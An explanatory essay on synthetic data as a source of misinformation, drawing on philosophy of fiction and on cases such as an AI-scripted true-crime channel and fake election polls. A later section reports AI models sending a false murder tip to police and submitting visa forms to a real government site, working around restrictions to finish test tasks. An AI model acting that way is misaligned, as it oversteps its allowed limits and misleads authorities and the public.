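# Synthetic data as a source of misinformation, and responsibility for generated fiction

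## The basic terms of synthetic data and false information

Synthetic data is data produced by a model or program rather than recorded from the world. Examples include a simulated weather log and a doctor's note about a patient who never existed. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made such notes easy to produce. Developers, hospitals and teachers now use these models to generate invented people, events and documents in bulk for training other models, testing and lessons. Such material is generated fiction. The people who request it know it is invented, but some of it later reaches readers and institutions that have no way of knowing, or ends up in other models' data, and then passes as fact.

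### Why anyone wants invented data

Synthetic data is older than language models. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026), the paper on NVIDIA's open-source tool for generating datasets, cites an early case from 1947, when Robert Richtmyer and John von Neumann simulated neutron histories. The paper says synthetic data is useful because real data may be scarce, costly, sensitive, dangerous or impossible to get, and because whoever designs a dataset controls what goes into it.

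Data scarcity most affects the companies that build language models. They need trillions of tokens (the words or pieces of words that models read and write), and the supply of good human writing is not keeping pace with demand. Some languages have little of it to begin with. *BhashaKritika* (2025) reports generating about 540 billion tokens to train models on Indian languages and topics.

Hospitals use synthetic data mainly to protect privacy. Synthea, an open-source program, simulates patients one at a time from birth to death. According to NIH's *Synthea Synthetic Data Overview*, it works from census figures and published disease statistics, and no real person's data goes into its disease models. MITRE, a US research organisation, reports that medical students at the University of Michigan use Synthea's records to learn medical software. NVIDIA describes a way of testing language models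 on invented triage notes, the brief records that staff make when a patient arrives, so that no real record leaves the hospital. However, Greco and colleagues warn that generators starting from real records can leak details from them.

Control matters most for rare or dangerous cases. A tester who wants to know how a complaints system handles a furious customer reporting a gas leak in two languages can simulate a hundred such customers instead of waiting for a real one. But these simulations reflect what their designers already knew, and Greco and colleagues concede that synthetic data is weaker where the subject is new or poorly understood, because nobody can write good checks for it.

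Not all synthetic data is fiction. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares training text made of web pages that a model has rephrased with textbook chapters that a model has written from scratch. A reader could in principle check a rephrased page against its original, which isn't possible for an invented patient.

### From a template to a thousand scenarios

Asking a model a thousand times for a realistic patient works badly, because it keeps producing the same few types. When NVIDIA's researchers had a language model generate a US population unaided, it failed to reproduce even the age distribution. Designers therefore decide how the patients should vary before the model generates any text.

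Synthetic data can start with a template, which is a prompt with blanks for details such as a name, an illness and a date. Three blanks with ten possible values each give a thousand different prompts. The blanks for people usually draw on a list of personas, which are profiles of invented individuals. *PersonaFactory* (2026) describes a list of 743,010 personas, each with a background and writing habits that include typing errors and emoji. Other lists are modeled on a real population. In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025), a program draws each persona's age, education, occupation and income from census data, so that the proportions across the whole list match those of the population.

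In the next step, called sampling, a program picks a value for every blank, in the proportions the designer has set. The model then writes the scenario. The designer reads a few results, corrects the template and runs it again at full scale.

Some pipelines build much more than a single document. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's report on a model for personal devices, describes invented users who each have 10 to 14 contacts and weeks of emails, calendar entries and files. The pipeline creates these in order, with contacts before the emails that mention them. After that, a model proposes tasks for an AI assistant to carry out in this invented world.

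Filtering then discards much of the generated data. In one project that Greco and colleagues describe, the pipeline generated 300,000 candidate database queries and kept 96,500. In another, 50,000 starting points yielded about 7,000 usable records of web searches. At those rates, a thousand finished scenarios take between about 3,100 and 7,100 attempts. The filters look for broken formats, duplicates, incoherence and failed tasks. Meta's filters also remove what *Muse Glimmer 30B* calls "fourth-wall" breaks, after the theatre term for moments when performers acknowledge that they are in a play. This is meant to prevent the assistant from distinguishing its simulated world from a real one, but it also leaves fewer signs of the text's origin.

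In the last step, the tool writes the scenarios to a file, one per row. It can also upload the file, together with the settings that produced it, to Hugging Face, a public site for datasets. Any other information that accompanies the file depends on how well its makers document it.

### One invented patient

Danielle Everett is an invented patient whose full record appears in NVIDIA's *Data Designer Tutorial*. Her record began as a row in a file of 820 symptom descriptions with their diagnoses. The row listed pain, poor balance, a cough and weak limbs, with a diagnosis of cervical spondylosis, or wear in the neck. Faker, a program that generates random names and addresses, supplied identities for the patient and her doctor. The template, which also appears in NVIDIA's *Seeding with an External Dataset*, told the model to write up the visit as that doctor, in the style of a busy physician,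 and to "respond with only the notes, no other text."

The model wrote two such notes in about six seconds. Everett's note lists a blood pressure of 126/78, an MRI scan in 2022, two daily medicines and a referral to neurology, none of which were in the file or the profile.

| Field | Content | Where it came from | Sign of invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and symptoms | Cervical spondylosis; neck pain, weak limbs | Starting file | None |
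| patient_sampler | Full profile, with an address in Alaska and New Zealand as the country | Faker | The field's name; the impossible address |
| doctor_sampler | Shannon Murphy, occupation "Secretary, company" | Faker | The field's name; the occupation |
| Patient number | PT-C84D9E64 | Random generator | None |
| Name and date of birth | Danielle Everett, 8 February 1950 | Copied from the profile | None |
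| Physician | Dr. Murphy | Copied from the profile | None |
| Dates of onset and visit | 2024 | Random generator | None |
| Physician's notes | A complete clinical note | Language model | A birth date in 1988 |

No field labels the record as synthetic. The word "sampler" in two field names is a hint only to someone who knows the software. Users are also most likely to delete those two fields, because other columns have already copied what they need from them, and NVIDIA's tool has a standard export step for removing such intermediate columns. Without them, the only oddity left is the birth date. The template never passed Everett's date of birth to the model, so the model made up a different one. The tutorial includes no check on finished notes, so the mismatch remained. It would not prove much to a later reader, because real charts contain similar errors. The note ends with a doctor's signature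 and a line identifying it as part of an electronic health record.

Synthetic records can include markers that show they are not real. A sample patient in MITRE's *Synthea Synthetic Data Overview* has an identifier that contains the Synthea project's web address, and a Social Security number that begins with 999, which no real number does. HL7, the body that sets standards for exchanging health records, has a code for marking test data, HTEST, and uses it on a dummy practitioner in its published examples. *test data in production* (2023), a blog post on health privacy, adds the code to examples so that nobody can confuse them with real patients.

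A comment in HL7's *FHIR 10580*, a discussion of how to publish test data, points out that marking records this way may defeat the test the data is for. It also warns that where test records sit among real ones, someone will use them by accident. Both points seem right, and the second gets stronger the further a record gets from its source. In the tutorial, only the title and the explanation around Everett's record make it plain that she is invented. That surrounding text is the fictional frame.

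### Misinformation, disinformation, hallucination and fabrication

Misinformation is false content that circulates as fact, whether or not anyone means to deceive. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) gives an example from February 2025. Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary that appears with search results, cited an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as if it were true, though nobody involved wanted to mislead anyone.

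Disinformation is false content that someone spreads to deceive, and it is a kind of misinformation in this broad sense. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a fraud in Hong Kong in early 2024, in which criminals staged a video meeting with fabricated versions of an employee's senior colleagues. The employee then authorised large transfers.

A hallucination is false content that a model presents as fact when nobody asked it to make something up. Air Canada's chatbot produced one when it misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. Shao also counts it as a hallucination when Google's system repeated a joke about bees. It seems more useful to keep the two cases separate, because a person wrote the joke, whereas the chatbot's error had no human author.

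Fabrication is invented content that someone or something presents as fact. Everett's note is not a fabrication in the tutorial, but it would become one if a clinic sent it unchanged to an insurer as evidence of a visit.

The terms overlap because they describe different aspects of a text. Hallucination refers to how a falsehood arose, fabrication refers to how it is presented, and disinformation depends on the purpose of whoever spreads it. Developers put great effort into reducing hallucination, but a model that never hallucinated would still write Danielle Everett's chart if prompted to invent one.

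### How published text reaches a model's answers

A text on the web can get into a model's answers through training or through retrieval.

Training begins with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that FineWeb, a cleaned collection of crawled pages, holds up to 15 trillion tokens. Developers then filter the pages. For Muse Glimmer, Meta applied fixed rules and automatic quality scores, and removed duplicates and text that overlapped with test questions. None of these steps establishes whether a page is true. The model then repeatedly predicts the next token of this text, and after each round the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to improve the predictions. The weights retain what the model absorbs but, as Hohensinner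 and colleagues explain, do not link back to the pages. The training text also has a cutoff date, which for Muse Glimmer is 4 January 2026.

Retrieval happens later, while the model is answering a question. Software runs a search and copies passages from the pages it finds into the model's input, and the model writes an answer from those passages and what it learned in training. The "search the web" function in chatbots works this way. Retrieval makes up for the end date of the training data, since a model has no other way to learn about last week's events. It does not change the model's weights, and the model keeps nothing from the pages after the conversation ends.

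Uptake is the entry of a text into a model's answer through retrieval, or into the model itself through training. If someone posted Everett's note on a public website without the tutorial around it, retrieval could carry it into an answer as soon as a search engine listed the page. Deleting the page would end this once the search engine caught up. Training would carry the note only into models whose developers crawled the site while it was up. Deleting the page would not remove the note from those models, because, as Hohensinner and colleagues report, there is still no general method for erasing a particular piece of data from a trained model.

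### How much training data is synthetic

Few developers disclose the make-up of their training data, but some recent figures are public. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe a 20-trillion-token training mix for a large open model. DatologyAI, which prepared the mix, generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text and code. If all of that went into the mix, about two fifths of the mix was synthetic. Greco and colleagues put the output of NVIDIA's tool at about 10 trillion tokens across all its uses. *It's All Training* (2026) trained small models only on synthetic text, nearly 80 billion tokens generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. For the same amount of computing, those models did better than models trained on filtered web text.

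These totals measure machine-written text, and invented people and events are a smaller part of it. About 6.5 trillion of DatologyAI's tokens are rephrased web pages. Still, invented material is now common in training data. The training sets that NVIDIA lists for its 2026 model Nemotron 3 Ultra include one synthetic collection on moral scenarios and another for legal skills. Hohensinner and colleagues see a further difficulty in training on generated text of any kind. The model that wrote the text was itself trained on data that is often undisclosed, so a developer who uses the text also relies on sources that nobody outside that model's company can inspect.

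## What separates fiction from fabrication

Danielle Everett's note is fiction in NVIDIA's tutorial, but the same text would be a fabrication in an insurance claim. The note is equally untrue in both places, so falsity can't explain the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's first attempt at a definition is that fiction misrepresents the world without aiming to deceive its intended readers. That doesn't explain how readers come to know what they are reading. Two philosophical theories, both written about novels, plays and pictures, examine the question further.

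### Fiction as pretended assertion

The philosopher John Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, sets a newspaper report beside the opening of a novel. In the report, Eileen Shanahan of the *New York Times* writes that a group of officials rejected President Nixon's idea for reducing property taxes. The novel, Iris Murdoch's *The Red and the Green*, begins with a lieutenant pottering in a garden outside Dublin in April 1916. Both writers use ordinary words in their ordinary senses, but only Shanahan makes an assertion. Searle gives four rules for assertions:

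- The speaker commits herself to the truth of the statement.
- She must be in a position to give evidence or reasons for it.
- It must not already be obvious to both her and her audience.
- She commits herself to believing it.

A reporter who breaks these rules is mistaken, has too little evidence, is stating the obvious or is lying. None of these criticisms applies to Murdoch. She has made no error if there was never such a lieutenant, and no discovery if there happened to be one.

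Searle argues that Murdoch pretends to make assertions, rather than performing a separate kind of speech act called storytelling. If storytelling were a separate speech act, he says, sentences would need a second, fictional set of meanings, and readers would have to learn the language again. Someone who pretends to be Nixon to get past the Secret Service is deceiving people, whereas someone who pretends to be Nixon in a game of charades is only performing, and fiction is the second kind of pretending. This pretending is possible because writers and readers share conventions that suspend the rules of assertion without changing what the words mean. Searle observes that stories would look like lies to a person who didn't know those conventions.

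On this account, the author decides whether a text is fiction, because nobody can pretend without intending to. The account also implies that no feature of the wording identifies fiction, since novelists write the same kinds of sentences as reporters. For example, Dr Watson introduces a Sherlock Holmes story as an adventure that happened to him and his friend, as a memoirist would.

Most works of fiction include some claims the author vouches for, and a claim is one of these if getting it wrong would count as a mistake. Conan Doyle set the Holmes stories in the real London, so if Holmes took an impossible route from Baker Street to Paddington Station, Conan Doyle would have made a mistake. On Searle's reading, Tolstoy sincerely asserts the line about happy families that opens *Anna Karenina*.

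### Fiction as a prop

Kendall Walton's *Make-Believe and Its Role in Pictorial Representation and the Acquisition of Knowledge* (1992) starts with a child riding a hobby horse around the house. The stick is a poor substitute for a horse as transport, but within the game it is a horse, and the child really rides it. Walton calls the stick a prop and calls whatever is true within the game "fictional".

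The prop and the players create the world of the game together. A child playing checkers across the room while the stick leans in a corner is not part of that world. Pictures are props too. Someone looking at Clarkson Stanfield's painting of a ship in heavy seas plays a game of seeing a ship, and may feel real tension while knowing that nobody is in danger. Walton's 1990 book, *Mimesis as Make-Believe*, extends the idea to novels, plays and films. In a passage Hancock quotes from the book, Walton compares their role to that of dolls and teddy bears in children's games.

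Props also limit what players may imagine. Suppose some children agree that every tree stump in a wood is a bear. A stump hidden under leaves is then a bear in their game, even if none of them has seen it. Semeijn (2023) explores a version of the theory in which the hidden stump doesn't count, because the rules cover only props that all the players know about. Something similar seems to hold for texts. A reader who takes a novel for a memoir doesn't know there is a game, so they aren't playing it badly.

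On this theory, fiction doesn't need an author. In the 1990 book, Walton imagines cracks in a rock that happen to spell out the beginning of a story about three bears. Nobody wrote it, yet a passer-by can enjoy it as a story. On Searle's account the text in the rock isn't fiction, since nobody pretended anything.

### Lying and indifference to truth

A liar makes a real assertion and breaks the rule that speakers should believe what they assert. Lying needs no conventions of its own, and it works only while the ordinary rules stay in force, because the listener relies on them. A novelist may not believe her sentences either, but she does not hide this.

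The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshitting from lying in his essay *On Bullshit* (1986). Liars keep track of the truth to lead others away from it, whereas Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true, as long as it has the desired effect, and hides that indifference from the audience.

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea to language models in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They prefer Frankfurt's term to "hallucination", which suggests that the model has misperceived something. They call text soft bullshit if its producer has no concern for truth, and hard bullshit if the producer also means to mislead the audience about what it is doing. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, because its makers designed it to produce convincing text. Whether it is also hard bullshit depends on whether a model can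 have intentions, which is much more contested. Shao holds in *New sources of inaccuracy?* that models have neither an intent to deceive nor any awareness of accuracy. That would rule out lying and hard bullshit, but not soft bullshit.

Sarah Fisher gives a more qualified answer in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (2024). She argues that a model can bullshit when it responds to a factual question with content it has not assessed for truth, but that suitable safeguards can prevent this.

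Fisher's restriction to factual questions matters a great deal for generated fiction. The model wrote Everett's note without regard for truth, and nobody wanted it to do otherwise. If indifference to truth were enough to make text bullshit, the word would apply to every generated bedtime story as well as to an airline chatbot's false account of its fares. The two differ in what people asked for and how the result reaches its readers.

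### An argument about frames

These ideas suggest a short argument about how generated fiction turns into something else:

1. A text is fiction because someone invites readers to imagine its content, not to believe it.
2. The invitation lies in the fictional frame, not in the sentences.
3. Copying can drop the frame.
4. So the same words can be fiction in one place and a fabrication in another.

The emphasis on imagining comes from Walton, and the claim that wording doesn't determine whether a text is fiction comes from Searle. Neither would accept the whole argument as it stands, and each step needs some revision.

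Imagining is a weak basis for the first step. Walton admitted in 1990 that he could not say what all cases of imagining have in common, according to another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine denies that imagining is essential to fiction. A reader can visualise the characters in *Pride and Prejudice*, but arguably has to stop reading to do it. Non-fiction also calls on the imagination, as when a good history of a siege makes its readers picture the hunger. Walton still thinks that something is true in a story only if readers are meant to imagine it, but he no longer thinks that this is enough, according to a review of *In Other Shoes* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

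Another difficulty is that novels contain some claims that readers are meant to believe, such as Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike. A novelist who writes about a recognisable person can even defame them.

All of this counts against the word "imagine", but the argument doesn't depend on it. It requires only that anyone who offers a fiction openly presents it as at least partly invented. Declining to vouch for a text is too weak a condition, since people who pass on rumours do that too.

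The second step draws too sharp a line between frame and sentences, because part of the frame can be in the text itself and remain there when the text is copied elsewhere. "Once upon a time" is enough to invite readers to imagine a story. Nobody mistakes Billy Pilgrim's instant trip to the planet Tralfamadore, in *Slaughterhouse-Five*, for news. The papers on bixonimania, an invented disease, included statements that they were made up.

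Even so, wording is not a sure sign of fiction, and realistic writing offers the fewest clues. García-Carpintero discusses a story by Julio Cortázar that contains the sentence "He had begun to read the novel a few days before," which has the grammar of an ordinary assertion. Synthetic data is much more like Cortázar's sentence than like a fairy tale, because its designers want it to pass as real, and Meta even filters out signs of pretence. For such data, the second step is nearly true, whatever its failings as a general theory of fiction.

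Searle would object that the frame is only evidence, and that the author's intention makes a text fiction. If a novelist writes a story in the form of a diary, tells nobody, and dies, the diary is fiction on Searle's account, however many historians it misleads. That may be right about the diary as a work, but the novelist has not invited anyone to do anything, because no reader can discover the intention. Gregory Currie's theory fits the argument better here because it treats making fiction as an act of communication, in which an author intends an audience to make believe.

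### Who issues the invitation when a model wrote the words

If models have no intentions of the relevant kind, they can't pretend, and on Searle's account they can't write fiction by themselves. The obvious alternative is to treat the person who wrote the prompt as the author, and Searle's treatment of plays gives this some support. He says a playwright mostly gives directions that actors follow, which makes a script rather like a recipe for pretence. NVIDIA's template for Everett's note is a recipe in much the same way. Its designer intended the whole note to be invented, though they did not choose her blood pressure or her second birth date.

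Judging a text by its writer's intention works less well once the text changes hands. Suppose one employee generates a thousand test patients and a colleague uploads them under the title "clinic records". The first employee's intention was innocent, but anyone who downloads the file has only the colleague's title to go by.

There may also be no invitation, as with the cracks in the rock. A reader can then reasonably treat the text as either a story or a record. In practice, the setting usually determines which reading people choose. The false answer from Air Canada's chatbot had no author, but the airline had invited customers to believe the chatbot by providing it to answer their questions.

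The best answer seems to be that the invitation comes from whoever puts the text in front of readers, and that the next person to pass it on can renew, change or omit it. The "someone" in the first step therefore need not be the author. This differs from Searle's view that the author determines whether a text is fiction.

### What copying changes

The April Fool's joke about bees makes it hard to deny that copying can remove a text's frame. If a page falls out of Murdoch's novel and the person who finds it believes the lieutenant is real, though, the page is still part of a novel, and the finder has made a mistake about it. On this objection, the fourth step confuses a text with what people do with it.

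The objection is sound, but the argument still holds if it is about each presentation of a text instead of the text itself. Everett's note in the tutorial remains fiction even if someone later submits the same words to an insurer, because submitting them is a separate act. In the same way, doing an impression of Nixon at a party is a separate act from doing it at the White House gate.

Fiction copied without its label is not necessarily a fabrication, because nothing in the text states that it is real. Readers infer what it is from its surroundings, so an invented clinical note in a folder of clinical notes looks like a record.

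A fabrication also does not require a liar. A clerk who files Everett's note believing it to be true presents an invention as fact, but under Searle's rules the clerk is sincere and mistaken. Calling the filed note a fabrication therefore does not settle whether anyone is to blame.

### The true-crime channel

In August 2024, people began sending tips to *The Denver Post* about a murder in Littleton, Colorado, and some asked why the paper had never covered it. They had seen a 26-minute YouTube video about an affair between a husband and his stepson that ended in a killing. Almost two million people had watched it, according to 404 Media's *A ‘True Crime’ Documentary Series Has Millions of Views*, and it had drawn 8,000 comments, according to The Star's *A 'true crime' video about a man’s 'secret affair' with his murderous* (2024). Elizabeth Hernandez, a reporter at the *Post*, called law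 enforcement officials and confirmed that the murder had never happened.

In *The biggest plot twist in a viral 'true crime' story?*, Larson (2025) found that none of the more than 150 videos on the channel True Crime Case Files told a real story. According to Futurism, ChatGPT wrote about half of the scripts and the channel's creator wrote the rest. Who wrote each script makes little difference to how the videos were framed, because the creator alone chose how to present them.

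The creator, whom Larson calls John, argued that "true crime" is the name of a genre and not a description. If so, the channel's name marked its stories as fiction, and viewers misread it. But Searle points out that what authors vouch for depends on the genre. A science-fiction writer may invent planets, while a realistic novelist has to get the streets of London right. True-crime authors vouch that the crime happened, and a documentary-maker who learned that the victim in an episode had never existed would have to admit to a disastrous mistake. The genre's name therefore gives viewers a reason to believe the stories.

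John's earlier work is also evidence against him. He had made AI parodies of Hallmark's formulaic romantic films, each with a note disclosing how he made it, and thought the most successful got perhaps 20 views. He then switched to videos about murder and left out the note. The new channel gained about 100,000 subscribers and earned him enough to live on. Hale (2025) reports that he called the discovery a "gold rush". Because John changed the subject and the labelling at the same time, the figures don't establish how much of the audience he gained by leaving out the note. But they do make it hard to believe that he left it out by accident, or that he thought viewers would realise without it that the videos were fiction.

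He had two further defences. The first was that the videos are a "vegan alternative to true crime", just as lurid but with no real victims. This has some merit. Charlie Shunick, whose sister was murdered in 2012, told Larson that real true crime can hurt survivors again. But she was furious that invented cases take up attention that families of missing people struggle to get. The videos would have spared real families just as well if they had been labelled as fiction.

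John also called the videos an absurdist art form and blamed viewers for failing to understand it. Some good fiction fools its audience for a while, and there were clues here, including a stilted narrator and a neighbourhood that didn't look much like Littleton. Hernandez saw through the video quickly, but she had been at the *Post* in 2014, when such a case would have been big news, and she had sources to call. Most viewers had neither advantage. An invitation to treat a video as fiction doesn't count if viewers need police contacts to detect it, so the videos were fabrications from the day John posted them.

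YouTube deleted the channel for breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, which John disputes. It told Larson that neither the use of AI nor the false claim to truth was the reason, so its decision does not settle the point.

### The Median Strategies polls

Median Strategies was an unknown polling firm that appeared online in August 2026 and promised "Trustworthy polling, rebuilt." Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet (2026) report in *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted* that it published at least three polls, on the races for governor in Wisconsin and Nevada and for mayor of Los Angeles. The Los Angeles poll put the mayor, Karen Bass, about 12 points ahead of her challenger, Nithya Raman. According to NOTUS's *Fake Poll Showing LA Mayor Karen Bass Leading Was a ‘Social Experiment’*, the poll was three pages long and had one sentence on method. It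 also claimed that 85.23% of one defeated candidate's voters now backed Bass.

Bass's campaign shared the result as a sign of momentum. LAist's *A fake poll fooled the LA mayor's campaign* describes how the *California Post* and several local television and radio stations also fell for it. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026) stated the essential fact that nobody had answered any questions for the polls.

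Median said little about its method, so *The New York Times* and the polling site FiftyPlusOne left it out of their databases. But Peoples and colleagues note that real pollsters often disclose very little, so a missing method makes a poll look weak rather than invented.

The size of a poll's error also doesn't determine whether the poll is a fabrication. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* reports that Median had Francesca Hong 23 points ahead in Wisconsin's Democratic primary, which she lost by half a point. If she had won by exactly 23, the poll would still have been a fabrication, because publishing a poll implies that real people gave the answers as well as that the totals are accurate.

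After a *Los Angeles Times* reporter began asking questions, Median withdrew the polls and described itself as a "short-term social experiment" in how unverified polling spreads. Rahil Prakash, a 21-year-old graduate, then told *The Guardian* that he had run it alone. Mediaite's *21-Year-Old Reveals Himself as Author of Widely Reported Fake Election Polls* reports that he said he had built the website with AI and had wanted to see whether fake polls could get through. He apologised to the campaigns and denied making money from the project.

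Prakash's later account of his purpose could make the polls fiction only if it showed that he had been inviting people to imagine them all along. Even if his account is entirely true, it gives a reason for the deception and confirms that there was one, because an experiment on whether people pass on false polls works only if they believe the polls are real. Median's own retraction, which told people not to cite the polls or treat them as genuine, fits this reading because it took back a factual claim, which a work of fiction would not need to do.

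Walton's theory allows a little more, because whether something is a prop depends on how people use it. A teacher can now hand out the Los Angeles poll as an exercise in which students play the campaign staff who received it. The exercise is a new presentation with its own frame, and it doesn't help the people who relied on the poll in August. On Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, the price of a contract on Bass winning rose from about 63 to 65 cents within fifteen minutes of Median's post.

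Prakash would have had better evidence of a research purpose if he had lodged a sealed plan with a third party beforehand, including a date for revealing the truth. LAist reports that it is unclear whether Median would have admitted the deception if journalists had not intervened. Mindy Romero, who directs the Center for Inclusive Democracy, said that reputable researchers don't run experiments like this. Such a plan might have answered part of her criticism and made the deception easier to excuse, but the polls would still have been fabrications until he revealed the truth.

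## How invented people and events come to be taken as real

Rahil Prakash wanted his polls to pass as real, at least for a while. Invented material can also pass as fact when nobody wants it to, because a program, a publisher or a researcher has moved it to a place where readers expect the truth. A leak occurs when generated fiction leaves the setting where people knew it was invented. Some leaks are accidents and others are part of a deception. Readers can rarely tell which from the text alone, so they need evidence about what the people involved knew.

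### A false tip about a murder

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, a message sent through the tip form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com appeared to offer the Philadelphia police information about one of the unsolved homicides on the site. It read, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." It named the street given on the page and placed the sighting around the time of the crime. It also asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant, but the fields for a name and contact details were empty.

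Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which lists the submission of sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of misbehaviour. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model's task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages." For each page, it had to think of something a visitor might do there and then do it. The obvious task on a page with a tip form is to send a tip, and because a tip needs a witness, the model invented one.

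NVIDIA's template had asked for a similar invention when it told a model to write as Danielle Everett's doctor, but that note went into a tutorial file. The witness statement went to a police department. Only the words "example tasks" marked it as fictional, and they appeared in the model's instructions, not in the statement itself.

Those instructions barred Claude from logging in or opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive. As Anthropic acknowledged, they "did not rule out form submissions." In a list with logins and purchases, "destructive" more naturally suggests deleting or damaging something, though a false tip could also count, since it may waste detectives' time or point them towards an innocent person. The ban on personal data may explain the empty contact fields. If so, the model followed the listed rules and still sent the police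 a false statement.

This would have been hard to fix by requiring everything the model typed to be true, because example tasks often need made-up content. Running the exercise on saved copies of webpages would have worked better, because the tip would have reached nobody.

The message had some odd features. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page gave no description of the perpetrator that anyone could match. The supposed witness also asked for a reply without leaving an address. A careful detective might have doubted the tip for these reasons, but real tips can also be vague and anonymous, and a real witness could have heard a description elsewhere.

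According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found the message in the website's tip records after Anthropic contacted them. It had been marked as spam, and they confirmed that it had never gone to investigators. Officials did not explain what had triggered the spam filter. It may have been the empty fields, the wording or something about the connection, so this case is poor evidence that the filter would stop a similar tip.

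Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, perhaps partly because there was so much material to search. Earlier that month, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described a search through roughly 481 million transcripts, the logs of what its models had done. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. That search was for signs of internet access and for incidents as serious as break-ins to real computer systems, which are much harder to miss than one polite message in a web form.

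The police heard about it after another nine days, on 7 October. Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October and says the company shared the finding as soon as its technical review was complete. Bot Mutiny cites a TechCrunch account in which Anthropic notified the department on the 7th and met with it the next day, which would explain the difference.

The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and told Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards. They saw no sign of a breach in their systems, but said this did not reduce "the seriousness of an AI system presenting fabricated information" as if it came from someone with knowledge of a homicide. They also noted that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

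Anthropic said that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task" and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, but added that further analysis might change its view. This is compatible with the police's account, since Anthropic was describing the model's purpose and the police were describing what arrived in their records. On the evidence so far, the tip was fabricated and reached the police by accident.

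But most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which holds the transcripts and has an interest in how people read them. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a lab that works on AI oversight, told TechCrunch it was encouraging that Anthropic had disclosed the incidents voluntarily, but said the incidents showed the need for independent verification.

### Twenty visa applications

Anthropic's models also sent 20 applications for nonimmigrant visas to the US State Department. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that one went through the department's public website in May 2026 and 19 more in August. The department had not processed any of them when Anthropic's reviewers discovered the submissions.

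These tests were supposed to run in practice environments, which stand in for real websites and let a model fill in a form without consequences. A practice environment does the same job that the tutorial did for Everett's record. According to Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, the practice environments failed to load, and the models then submitted the forms, all of them incomplete, to the government.

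Fortune describes what seems to be the visa incident, in which a model submitted forms to an unnamed government website when it was supposed to stop before submission. If so, the visa case is in one respect more worrying than the Philadelphia tip, where the instructions had not ruled out submitting forms. Anthropic says most of the behaviour in its report is "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task as given. Better instructions would have helped in Philadelphia, but a model that persists in this way may ignore them.

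If anyone had noticed the first application in May, they would have had about three months to prevent the other 19 in August. Unlike a clerk's misfiling of a single document, an automated leak that nobody detects can happen again whenever the same test runs.

Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It has moved some public evaluations offline and built software that, in tests, blocked every case in the report. It concedes that training models to behave well is not yet enough on its own. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had created on 4 October, responded by demanding that AI companies immediately disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents. Cross reports that it called this requirement "not optional."

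### Experts who do not exist

An invented person in a published article can reach thousands of readers, while a false witness on a police form reaches one at most. A job title can also make the invented person seem credible. News-USA Today quoted nonexistent experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, and Space Daily, a space news site, featured an invented NASA engineer.

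Attaching an invented person to a real institution makes a quotation from them more persuasive, and it also gives the institution opinions it may not hold. The institution is best placed to object. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, for example, knows who works for it, and a sceptical reader could start with its website. An invented NASA engineer is harder to rule out, because the agency has thousands of employees and many more contractors, and most of them have no public profile, so failing to find the person proves little.

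An invented expert or quotation does not by itself show that anyone at the publisher meant to deceive, because the same text can result from carelessness or intent. A writer may ask a chatbot for an article with expert comment and receive a fluent quotation attributed to a named person. If the writer wanted real experts, the quotation is a hallucination, and printing it unchecked is careless. Printing it is deliberate deception if the writer knew that no such person had spoken.

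A better-documented example of carelessness is the summer supplement that the *Chicago Sun-Times* distributed in May 2025. It recommended 15 books, ten of which did not exist, although they were attributed to real authors. It also quoted experts whom reporters could not trace. A freelance writer told 404 Media that he had used AI and had not checked the results. The newspaper had received the supplement from King Features, which supplies ready-made material to many papers, and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* also ran it.

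Each organisation in that chain could assume that an earlier one had done the checking. The newspaper relied on the supplier, the supplier on the writer, and the writer on a chatbot. Lawyers who file invented court citations make the same mistake as the writer, but their opponent and the judge have reason to look up the cases, while nobody has a comparable reason to look up an expert on summer leisure.

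The *Sports Illustrated* case is harder to attribute to carelessness. Futurism reported in November 2023 that the magazine's website had published product reviews by "Drew Ortiz", a supposed outdoorsman whose portrait was for sale on a site that sold AI-generated faces. The magazine's publisher, the Arena Group, blamed an outside supplier, AdVon Commerce. The Arena Group said AdVon had assured it that humans wrote the articles, some of them under pen names.

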